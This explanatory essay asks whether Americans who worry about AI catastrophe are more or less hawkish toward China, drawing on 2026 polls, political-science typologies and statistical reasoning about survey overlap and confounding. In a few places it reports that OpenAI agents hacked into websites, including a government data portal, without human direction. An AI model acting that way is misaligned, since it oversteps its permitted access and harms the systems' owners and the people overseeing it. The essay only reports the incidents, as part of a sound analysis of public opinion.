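# Are people who worry about AI catastrophe more or less hawkish toward China?

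## Why fear of AI could point either way on China

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, analysing images or planning. The United States and China are its two leading powers, and American politicians often describe their rivalry as a race. Many people also fear the technology. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). "AI-risk worry" means concern that AI will cause serious harm, and it covers fears that have little in common. Loss-of-control worry is the fear that AI systems will act on their own against human interests, up to causing human extinction. Misuse worry is the fear that people, including foreign governments, will use AI to do harm. Other people worry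 mainly about their jobs.

People are hawkish toward China if they favour strength, confrontation or denying China technology, and dovish if they favour restraint, negotiation or cooperation. Fear of AI could lead someone to either position, or have no effect on their views of China.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a joint slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft signalled agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that the United States leads China and should keep its lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Mint, *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*).

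### The common-enemy argument

The case for restraint has four premises: an AI catastrophe would harm Americans and Chinese alike; racing makes a catastrophe more likely, because neither side wants to pause for safety while the other gains ground; Washington can strike a bargain with Beijing; and each government can check that the other is keeping to it. If all four are true, a person who fears AI should want both countries to hold back together. Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a version of this case in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. He argues that no responsible country wants to unleash catastrophic risk, and that this instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails.

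Whether both countries would suffer together depends on the harm. If someone fears a Chinese cyberattack carried out with AI, Americans and Chinese have no common enemy, so the argument doesn't apply. Its defenders can reply that several of the worst harms do cross borders. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists attacks on infrastructure, bioweapons that people build with AI's help, and out-of-control AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online) as risks that concern both governments. The newspaper also reports that agents belonging to OpenAI, an American company, hacked into websites that included an Australian government data portal. It quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate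 attack. The reply is a good one for people who fear loss of control or terrorists, but it does little to answer those who fear the Chinese state.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, disputes the idea that competition keeps companies from slowing down. He wrote in September that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without asking permission, and he saw Amodei's appeal as an attempt to get rules that would hobble newer rivals. Amodei argues that voluntary action by a single company is not enough, so, as The Straits Times reports, he asked for common standards among democratic governments and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" like China. Trump's own reason for refusing gives some support to the idea that competition makes slowing down harder. If the United States presses on because China might overtake it, competition is at least removing a restraint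 on AI development. How much likelier that makes a catastrophe is harder to say, since it depends on how much safety work a slower pace would allow.

Greminger addresses the objection that a bargain is hard to reach in a fractured world by pointing out that states with opposed worldviews have acted together on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. In the past two years they have also agreed a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. But none of the environmental agreements required a great power to hold back a technology that it expected to determine who dominates the century. Nuclear proliferation is a closer precedent, though the main treaty there chiefly restrains states that do not have the weapons.

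The autumn of 2026 brought some evidence that the US and China were willing to talk, though neither leader had yet offered to give anything up. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later, Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails". But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

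The argument looks weakest on verification. Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, asks whether the text on the incident channel defines an "incident", which might be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Greminger responds by proposing something less ambitious, a light framework of shared definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses to emergencies. He thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the rivals to negotiate. He may well be right, but an alert line needs little verification because a government loses little if the other side cheats on it, and for the same reason it does not slow anyone down. People who want mutual restraint need an agreement that requires more verification.

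### The rivalry argument

Fear of AI can also make people more hawkish toward China. Someone who thinks AI is powerful and dangerous may also believe that it will be built whatever the United States decides, and that China would be less careful with it than America or would turn it against others. That person should want the United States to stay ahead and to deny China the means of catching up, above all advanced chips. Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* reports that Trump made part of this argument in a CBS interview in November 2026, when he said, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," and added that "China has no guardrails". But in September he had dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax, and his version of the argument relies mostly on AI's power and leaves out the danger. A worried hawk accepts the danger and concludes that it would be worse in Chinese hands.

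If the danger is loss of control, the first country to build the AI is harmed by it and gains nothing from winning the race. The best reply is that a country with a lead has time for testing that it would not have if it were level with its rival. That works only if the leader is willing to slow down and use the time that way. In September, Trump refused to, though by November he was saying that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

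The claim that someone will build it anyway faces a moral objection. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report on the poll, said she could not see why Americans had to do something because China was doing it. The claim also faces a logical objection. Each country may be building because it expects the other to, in which case the two governments are producing the outcome together and could in principle stop. Hawks reply that Washington controls only its own decisions, and that if it stopped alone, China would keep building. That is a sound argument against stopping alone, but it leaves open whether the two could stop together.

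The claim that China will inevitably build advanced AI also fits poorly with the hawk's case for withholding chips, because withholding them could not then prevent it. Trump came close to saying this on 20 November, when he said that if American companies do not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". (He also said that he wanted only older chips sold, and that he could accept selling none.) Supporters of denial therefore have to make the more modest claim that China will get there later and with less computing power, and that the delay is worth having. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it accepts that AI policy can change the timetable, which is what supporters of a joint slowdown want it to do.

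Xi's statements count against the premise that China would be careless. Besides his remarks in Shenzhen, he called in July for measures to prevent AI risks, as Greminger mentions. A hawk can fairly answer that speeches are not evidence of how Chinese laboratories test their models, but neither is the assertion that China has no guardrails. The premise also contains two charges, carelessness and hostility. Carelessness is a problem for people worried about loss of control, which gives them a reason to want Chinese developers to learn better safety methods. Those worried about misuse fear a hostile and competent China, and better Chinese control over AI would not reassure them.

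### What divides two equally frightened people

Imagine two people who are equally sure that advanced AI could kill millions. One trusts the Chinese government to act sensibly when its own survival is at stake, thinks people can choose the pace of AI, and believes each side could detect cheating. The other disagrees on all three points. The first will want a joint slowdown, and the second will want to win the AI race. More fear would push them further apart, because each would hold more strongly to the course that already seemed safer.

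Most people presumably hold some mixture of these beliefs. Distrust of Beijing does not by itself rule out a treaty, because distrust is the reason for wanting verification. Someone who distrusts China can favour restraint if they expect to catch any cheating, and someone who rather trusts China may still oppose a deal that nobody could check. Of the three beliefs, the one about verification probably matters most to people who distrust China, while the one about inevitability matters most to people who think no agreement between Washington and Beijing could restrain other countries or private companies.

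### Hawks and doves in political science

Neither argument explains why people trust or distrust another country to begin with. Political scientists have a partial account, based on surveys of Americans after the Vietnam War, which found two dimensions in people's beliefs about foreign policy. Militant internationalism is the view that using or threatening force works and is sometimes right. Cooperative internationalism is the wish to work with other countries toward common goals, often through international institutions. *Faces of Internationalism in a Transitional Environment* (Wittkopf, 1994) reported post-Cold War polls suggesting that both dimensions had persisted.

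Strictly, "hawk" and "dove" refer to positions on the militant dimension. According to *Taking Foreign Policy Personally* (2015), the two camps disagree about what force achieves. Hawks believe that strength and visible resolve keep the peace, and that signs of weakness invite aggression. Doves think displays of strength often backfire by frightening the other side and escalating the conflict until both are worse off. The rivalry argument resembles the hawks' deterrence model, with AI in place of missiles, and the claim that racing causes disaster resembles the doves' model.

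Because the two dimensions are separate, a person can be high on both. Holsti and Rosenau (1990), in *The Structure of Foreign Policy Attitudes among American Leaders*, crossed them to get four types, which Carlson, Blum and McKeown also set out:

| | Supports cooperative internationalism | Opposes cooperative internationalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Supports militant internationalism** | Internationalist | Hardliner |
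| **Opposes militant internationalism** | Accommodationist | Isolationist |

KJZZ describes Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, as more hawkish on China than the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who favours selling China American chips. Yet Bessent said on 10 November that the United States expected to exchange testing methods with China and open a direct line for serious incidents, while having "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). People who worry about AI can likewise want both an American lead and a treaty with China, so support for talks in a poll does not show that respondents oppose rivalry.

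General hawkishness also differs from hawkishness toward China. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured general hawkishness with four statements, including that war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests and that military force is never justified (scored in reverse). None of the four mentions China, so a respondent who scored as hawkish might have been thinking of Russia or Iran.

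Feelings about national power may also matter. *Hawks Become Us*, which draws on surveys in the United States, China and elsewhere, argues that people become more hawkish when they feel their own state is the stronger party. If so, news of an American lead in AI could harden opinion toward China whether or not people fear AI. Chan, the Brookings fellow, by contrast, thinks Trump's confidence gives him leeway to approve talks.

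### The possibility that the two attitudes are unrelated

Both arguments assume that people's views on AI shape their views on China, but they may not. Jungherr and colleagues, who surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries including the United States and China, start from the observation that most people know little about military AI and judge it by their general attitudes. These include attitudes toward AI as a technology, which people encounter in chatbots and the news, and attitudes toward military force. The study treats the two as separate sources of opinion, so someone who is sceptical of AI in everyday life may still support its use by the army, and someone who likes AI may reject its military use because they oppose force. The study is about military AI, so extending this to China is an inference. If it holds, worry about AI comes from views of technology, hawkishness toward China comes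 from views of foreign policy, and knowing one tells you almost nothing about the other.

The no-relation hypothesis could be wrong if both attitudes have a common cause. *Taking Foreign Policy Personally* found that people's personal values also predict their views on foreign affairs. Those who prize security, conformity and tradition tend toward militant internationalism, while those who prize universalism, a concern for all human beings, tend toward cooperative internationalism. A security-minded person might therefore fear both AI and China. But the study found that isolationists also score high on security, conformity and tradition, apparently because withdrawing from the world is another way to deal with threats, so a fearful person need not want confrontation. Party loyalty could also link the two attitudes, if supporters of one party both worry more about AI and want less conflict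 with China. The hypothesis could still be roughly right if these links are weak, but the study did not cover AI, so it does not show whether they are.

A survey could also mislead if it found no correlation between fear of AI and views on China. Respondents might not connect the two subjects. Or half of them might fear AI and so want a deal with China, while the other half fear it and so want to beat China, and the two effects would cancel in the average even though fear strongly influenced everyone's views. To tell these cases apart, a pollster would also have to ask whether respondents trust China, whether they think AI is inevitable and whether they think a deal could be verified.

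## What surveys measure as worry about AI and as hawkishness toward China

Pollsters usually ask about fear of AI and about China in separate questions, and they word both in many ways. Whether people who worry about AI are more hawkish toward China depends partly on which worry and which kind of hawkishness a survey measured.

Most of the recent measures of worry come from two American polls conducted in September 2026. CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

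### Four kinds of worry

Depending on the question, between a third and about four-fifths of Americans count as worried about losing control of AI. CBS asked about this almost directly, and most Americans worried that AI models will "act on their own to harm people", according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). AP-NORC's closest question was about what the government should do, and about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. That is a weaker measure of fear, since someone who thinks a runaway AI unlikely can still want the government to guard against one. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

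In the CBS poll, even more people worry about misuse, meaning that others will use AI models to do harm, than about models acting alone. The person misusing AI could be a fraudster, a terrorist or a foreign army, but many respondents apparently think of foreign states. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm people. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2025 Gallup poll thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within 20 years. Some questions straddle misuse and loss of control. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", the most widely shared fear in that survey. Respondents could have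 been picturing either a Chinese hacker or an AI that nobody was directing, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems over the summer with no human telling them to.

The question about AI's pace is the easiest to compare across polls, and the figures for "too fast" agree closely. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% called the pace about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for "too fast" in February, but Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, and only 19% said the pace was about right. People without a firm view seem to choose the middle answer when "not sure" isn't offered, although the two surveys were also seven months apart and used different panels.

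Knowing that someone thinks AI is moving too fast tells a pollster little about which harm they fear. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, is afraid that self-driving trucks will take his job, and he also brought up *The Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher, talked mostly about children and privacy. People can also worry about AI without minding its speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, had "all the normal concerns", including that AI could make people lazy and cost them personal connections, but said the speed didn't really bother her, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nor does everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast want to do something about it. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and about a third were unsure or gave no answer,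 according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some poll questions about pace measure surprise. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, which both enthusiasts and pessimists could say.

The remaining general concern is mostly about ordinary life. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Overall, 57% called AI bad for society, although respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other respects, but fear for jobs is still a separate belief that doesn't involve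 rogue AI or a foreign enemy.

These worries also differ by party, which matters because party shapes views on China as well. A high risk of greater inequality was seen by 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans, and a high risk of extinction by 40% and 24%. Majorities of both parties saw high risks from hacking and to jobs. The partisan gap on whether AI is developing too fast varies by poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so in AP-NORC's survey, whereas YouGov (2026) had found 71% and 66% in a poll for The Economist at the end of May. Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, and Republicans may have followed him. But CBS polled the week before AP-NORC and found that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship, so differences in wording or in who answered may explain at least part of the difference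 between the two polls.

### Agreeing that AI is a risk and worrying about it

All the figures so far come from people who were asked about AI, and most people will agree that something is a concern when a pollster raises it. An older survey measured how far that agreement goes. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the results to match the population.

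Rethink Priorities started from a YouGov poll in which 18% of respondents were very concerned, and 28% somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. The group pointed out that people might have been reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they felt, so it asked about each separately.

Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on them and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. When asked about likelihood, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%. AI came last of the five named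 threats with 4%, behind climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. A respondent could have told YouGov that she was somewhat concerned about extinction, told Rethink Priorities that she hardly ever thought about AI, and picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction without contradicting herself.

The 2023 levels are out of date, as Rethink Priorities expected when it warned that events and news coverage could still shift opinion substantially. Its models of how the attitudes relate to one another may have held up better. In those models, daily worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good, less strongly with expecting extinction, and least strongly with expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. Rethink Priorities suggested that this could be because job losses are easier to imagine than extinction, or because "more harm than good" covers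 every kind of pessimism. On either explanation, a poll that asks people how worried they are about AI will mostly measure general concern, and it would be a mistake to interpret the answers as fear of losing control.

The measures also differed in which policies they predicted support for. People who worried more, expected more harm or thought extinction more likely were all more inclined to support a pause on some AI research. When Rethink Priorities asked about a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, people who worried more or thought extinction more likely were also more inclined to support it, but these links were not robust. If the measures predict different views on AI itself, there is no reason to expect them to predict the same views on China.

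Whether a survey asks people to rate risks or rank them can change which party looks more worried about AI. In 2023, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Many more Democrats than Republicans picked climate change, and respondents could pick only one cause. In a 2026 ABC poll that asked people to rate each risk separately, Democrats were much more worried about AI than Republicans. Three years of news might explain some of the reversal, but the difference in question format would tend to produce it even if no one's opinion had changed.

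### Five kinds of hawkishness

The first kind of hawkishness is seeing China as a threat. AP-NORC has a standard question that asks Americans whether another country is a close ally, friendly but not a close ally, neither friendly nor an enemy, or an enemy. In February 2026, 41% called Russia an enemy, according to AP-NORC (2026). The same question about China would measure hostility without mentioning technology. The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for more caution in AI development, asked a narrower question in June 2024 and found that most voters were worried about China stealing American companies' most powerful models, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. A person can worry about theft and still want good relations with China otherwise.

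The second is wanting the United States to lead in AI. Most people in the CBS poll thought the country must develop AI faster than China. AP-NORC asked how important competition with other countries such as China should be in the government's approach, and slightly under half called it extremely or very important. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, without mentioning China, and the comparable share was 43%. Only the CBS question produced a majority, perhaps because it is easier to agree that something is necessary than to call it very important.

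The third is denying China technology. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 voters whether it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China. Overall, 63% said yes and 14% disagreed, and support was 73% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats. The question was about models, but the debate in Washington is mainly about the chips that run them, and voters might well treat the two differently.

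The fourth is building military AI. In March 2026 CBS asked 2,500 adults whether the military should use AI to analyse military and intelligence data, and its *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes "some collective skepticism" about the idea. Support for it is only loosely a view about China. A respondent might favour it to protect soldiers in the Middle East, or oppose it because they think AI makes mistakes.

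The fifth measure of hawkishness is refusal to cooperate. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently. They split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats choosing coordination and six in ten Republicans choosing to act independently. Here too, "other countries" is vague. A voter thinking of Britain and Japan may choose coordination but oppose cooperating with China, and an isolationist may choose independent action without wanting to confront anyone.

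Support for these five positions doesn't always follow the same pattern. Banning exports has majority support in both parties, while cooperation divides them. Both are reasonable measures of hawkishness, so a researcher's view of how partisan hawkishness is would depend on which one they used. Answers also depend on what the pollster has just said. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning group, asked people about their preferred AI policy twice, the second time after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, which the group reports as a 14% increase. If a survey brings up China before asking about the pace of AI, the question order could create or hide a link between people's views on the two.

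### Which links the questions build in

The table compares the four worries with the five kinds of hawkishness. "Separate" means the two questions share no content, so a correlation between the answers would be a finding about people's opinions. "Overlap" means a single belief can produce both answers, so part of any correlation comes from the wording. The word after "Overlap" gives the direction in which the overlap pushes a worried person's answers.

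| | China is a threat | The US should lead | Deny China technology | Build military AI | Refuse cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI will act on its own to harm people** | Separate | Separate | Separate | Overlap, dovish | Separate |
| **People will use AI to harm others** | Overlap, hawkish | Separate | Overlap, hawkish | Overlap, either way | Separate |
| **AI is developing too fast** | Separate | Overlap, dovish | Separate | Separate | Separate |
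| **General concern, such as lost jobs** | Separate | Separate | Separate | Overlap, dovish | Separate |

Worry about misuse overlaps most with hawkishness toward China. Someone who believes that China will attack the United States with AI will say yes when CBS asks about people using AI to harm others, and will also say that China is a threat. Among such respondents, a correlation between the two answers would count one belief twice. The AI Policy Institute's question about export bans has a similar problem because it described the buyers as potential adversaries, and fear of what an adversary would do with a model is the obvious reason to withhold it. Pollsters could remove much of this overlap by asking separately about criminals, terrorists and foreign governments. Worry about military AI could go with either more or less hawkishness, since a person who is afraid of armies using AI to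 kill may have in mind the Chinese army, the American one, or both.

Worry about losing control of AI doesn't inherently involve a foreign enemy. A respondent might imagine a Chinese model escaping, but nothing in the CBS wording suggests this, and the best-known case of agents breaking loose in 2026 involved an American company. If people with this worry were unusually hawkish or dovish, that would be more informative than the same finding about people who worry about misuse. The exception is military AI. A question about weapons that choose their own targets describes a machine acting on its own to harm people, so people who worry about loss of control will almost automatically answer no. CBS's question about analysing intelligence data avoids most of this problem.

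AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, which is why the "too fast" answer overlaps with wanting to lead. An American can consistently want the country to slow down and stay ahead of China if China slows too, or if the American lead is large enough that the country could slow down and still be ahead. Otherwise the two views conflict. General concern about AI overlaps with opposition to its military use because some people don't trust AI to do things well, not because of worries about jobs. In the March CBS survey, people who would not let AI manage their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis.

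### Two worried respondents

Two invented respondents, Ruth and Walter, answer every worry question the same way. Both say that AI is developing too fast and will destroy jobs, and both worry about models acting on their own and about people using them to do harm. Any pollster would count both as worried, and one who added up their answers would give them the same score.

Ruth thinks companies are building systems they don't understand. When she says people will misuse AI, she means scammers and governments that spy on their own citizens, including her own government. Walter thinks China will use AI to shut down the power grid. He thinks AI development is moving too fast because American companies release models before they can stop Beijing from stealing them. He said yes to the survey question about models acting on their own because he had read about OpenAI's agents.

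A pollster then asks them about China. On AP-NORC's scale, Ruth says China is neither friendly nor an enemy, and Walter calls it an enemy. Walter agrees that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and he sees no conflict with his answer about pace because he wants Washington to slow China down. Ruth disagrees because she thinks the race is why nobody is being careful. Walter supports a ban on exporting models to China, and Ruth opposes it because she expects it would end any chance of a deal. He wants the military to use AI to analyse intelligence, but she doesn't trust it to. On regulation, Ruth chooses to coordinate with other countries and Walter chooses to act independently.

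Suppose that a survey of 100 people contains 40 Ruths, 40 Walters and 20 people who are not worried about AI. If half of the unworried people are hawkish toward China, the cross-tabulation shows no relationship between worry and hawkishness, because half of the worried people are hawkish too. If the pollster had also asked which danger worried people most, the Ruths would have named loss of control and the Walters misuse, and the table would have shown that the first group was entirely dovish and the second entirely hawkish. Real respondents would not divide nearly this neatly, but the extra question is easy to ask, since Rethink Priorities' ranking question shows that people will choose one danger over the others when a pollster makes them.

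### What the two polls show about worry and China together

Neither CBS's article nor AP-NORC's account of its September poll reports how people who worry about AI answered the question about China. CBS does break down some answers by attitude, but only by attitudes about AI and jobs. For instance, it reports that concern about losing jobs is especially pronounced among people who want the government to restrict AI. The cross-tabulations for its May 2026 poll (CBS News, 2026) break answers down by sex, age, ideology, party, race and education, but not by other opinions. Most pollsters publish their results this way. AP-NORC compares parties and age groups. Anyone with the public-use data that AP-NORC lists for the September poll could compare how people who said "too fast" and everyone else rated competition with China.

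The published party figures allow a guess at how much of a link between worry and support for coordination party alone would create. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and Fox News found that roughly 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans want to coordinate with other countries on AI rules. If the parties were equal in size and worry had no bearing on support for coordination within either one, 52% of the people who say "too fast" would favour coordination, against 47% of the rest. With YouGov's party figures on pace, 71% and 66%, the difference shrinks to about one point.

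This estimate is rough because it leaves out independents and combines a poll of adults with a poll of voters. Still, a gap of about five points in real survey data would not be evidence that fear of AI changes anyone's view of cooperation. An analyst would have to compare worried and unworried people within each party, or fit a model that holds party fixed, before attributing the gap to fear of AI.

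## What two separate majorities reveal about their overlap

The September CBS News poll found that a majority worried about AI acting on its own and a majority wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. These overall percentages don't establish that the typical American holds both views, or that fear of AI does nothing to weaken the wish to beat China. Two majorities of the same sample must share some members, but if each is 51% of the sample, the overlap could be anywhere from 2% to 51% of it.

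News reports often leave this overlap unclear. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's account of its own September poll, which found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity and that "they're split" on whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. "They" could mean the whole sample or only the 63%. If the whole sample split evenly, anywhere from 21% to 79% of those who saw the risk would accept slowing down. If only the 63% are meant, the quoted figures don't show whether their views differ from those of other respondents. On either reading, the figures can't show that fear of China drives the disagreement over AI rules, as the headline claims.

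### The limits on the overlap

Let *p* be the share of people who are worried about AI and *q* the share who want to compete with China. The share who are both must lie between

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p,\; q).$$

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because the overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two groups. The lower bound holds because only 1 − *p* of the sample is not worried, so if a larger share wants to compete, at least the excess must come from the worried.

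AP-NORC's September poll found that 64% think AI is developing too fast and 45% stress competition with China, according to a Turkish report on the poll, TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor*. Out of 100 people, all 45 who stress competition could be among the 64 who worry that AI is moving too fast. At the other extreme, all 36 unworried people could stress competition, along with only nine of the worried. So between 14% and 70% of the worried stress competition with China.

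At the bottom of that range, 14% of worried people and 100% of unworried people want to compete, which would make the worried more dovish. At the top, 70% of worried people and no unworried people want to compete, which would make the worried more hawkish. If the two opinions were unrelated, 45% of each group would want to compete. AP-NORC's toplines would be the same in all three cases.

Using a more widely shared worry narrows the range but doesn't help much. TRT Haber reports that about 81% of the same sample called it very important to keep AI under human control. If that is the measure of worry, between 32% and 56% of the worried want to compete. But anywhere from none to all of the remaining 19% could want to compete, so the worried could be far more hawkish than everyone else or far less. Readers need to know more than the size of the overlap, because "more or less hawkish" is a comparison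 with people who don't worry.

The limits on the overlap also depend on which answers count as support for leading in AI. In June, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In a February Pew survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. If opinion didn't change between the surveys, as few as 10% of the people worried about AI's pace could think leading is extremely or very important, while at least 63% of them think it is at least somewhat important. Either number would be accurate, but they would give readers opposite impressions.

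### What party does to the comparison

In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats say AI is developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. In Pew's, 34% of Democrats think it is extremely or very important that the United States leads in AI, compared with 54% of Republicans. The split seems to suggest that worry about AI makes people care less about the United States leading.

It doesn't, because party alone can produce that pattern, as it could with support for coordination. We can see this with 1,000 people, half from each party, using the percentages above and again assuming that worry makes no difference within either party.

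| | Worried | Want the lead | Not worried | Want the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Democrats (500)** | 380 | 129 | 120 | 41 |
| **Republicans (500)** | 270 | 146 | 230 | 124 |
| **All (1,000)** | 650 | 275 (42%) | 350 | 165 (47%) |

Worried people are five points less likely to favor leading, but only because more of them are Democrats. The gap in support for coordination is just as large and is also in the dovish direction. A pollster who found both gaps might take them as independent signs of a dovish bloc, though party could explain both.

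For two groups of equal size there is a short formula for a gap of this kind. If the parties differ by *a* on worry and by *b* on wanting the lead, and *p* is the overall share who worry, then the gap is

$$\frac{a \times b}{4p(1-p)}.$$

Here that is 0.22 × 0.20 divided by 0.91, or just under 0.05. Because the formula multiplies the two differences, both have to be large for party to produce a large gap. If a survey found the worried 20 points less keen on leading than everyone else, party would explain about a quarter of that gap, and other factors would have to explain the rest.

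The example mixes two surveys that different organisations ran three months apart, and the Pew Research Center's question did not mention China. The equal split between parties is a safe assumption, since Pew's June sample was 52% Democrats and 48% Republicans, counting people who lean toward a party, and those shares give the same 42% and 47%. The figures on worry are less certain, and with the narrower party difference YouGov found in May, this gap too falls to about one point.

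Inferring individual opinions from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy. Democrats worry more and care less about leading, but that doesn't show whether the worried Democrats are the ones who care less. Within each party, worried people could even be more hawkish. Suppose that 35% of worried Democrats want the lead, compared with 32% of other Democrats, and that the figures for Republicans are 55% and 52%. Worried people are then three points more hawkish in both parties. But when the parties are combined, 43% of the worried want the lead, compared with 45% of the rest, because Democrats make up more of the worried group.

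The party figures don't narrow the possible range of the overlap either. The share of people who are both worried and keen to lead must be between 10% and 34% among Democrats and between 8% and 54% among Republicans. Averaging these ranges over two parties of equal size gives 9% to 44%, the same range the formula gives for the whole sample.

Age, like party, could affect the link between worry about AI and hawkishness. Pew found that only 26% of adults under 30 think it extremely or very important for the country to lead, against 56% of those 65 and over. The Los Angeles Times reports that people under 30 were also more worried than people 60 or older in AP-NORC's poll, so age would make worried people look less hawkish. But in YouGov's spring poll older adults were the less content group, with 18% satisfied with AI's pace against 28% of adults under 45. On those figures, age would make worried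 people look more likely to want the lead. An analyst can't predict the direction of age's effect from published tables and has to check it in the same data that produced the gap.

Sex probably matters less. Half of men and 36% of women want the lead. If women were ten points more likely than men to say that AI is developing too fast, sex alone would create a gap of about 1.5 points in support for the lead between people who say this and people who don't. Sex could still add to the effects of party and age, because men and women also differ on both, so correcting for party alone would solve only part of the problem.

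### How many worried people a poll needs

Suppose a pollster has everyone's individual answers and can simply compare the worried with the rest. The comparison may still be too imprecise to use. Say that 150 people in a sample of 1,000 are very worried about AI. The margin of error on the difference between them and the other 850 is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{150}+\frac{0.25}{850}} \approx 0.087,$$

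or about 9 points. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, which is the worst case, and the 1.96 sets the usual 95% level of confidence. About 85% of the uncertainty comes from the 150, so recruiting more unworried people would barely help. The five-point gap that party made in the example would be lost in the noise, and so would a real effect of the same size.

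Real polls are somewhat less precise, because pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on age, education and other traits. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults, the variance was 1.68 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. This ratio, called the design effect, multiplies every margin of error by its square root, here about 1.3, so the 9-point margin becomes 11 points.

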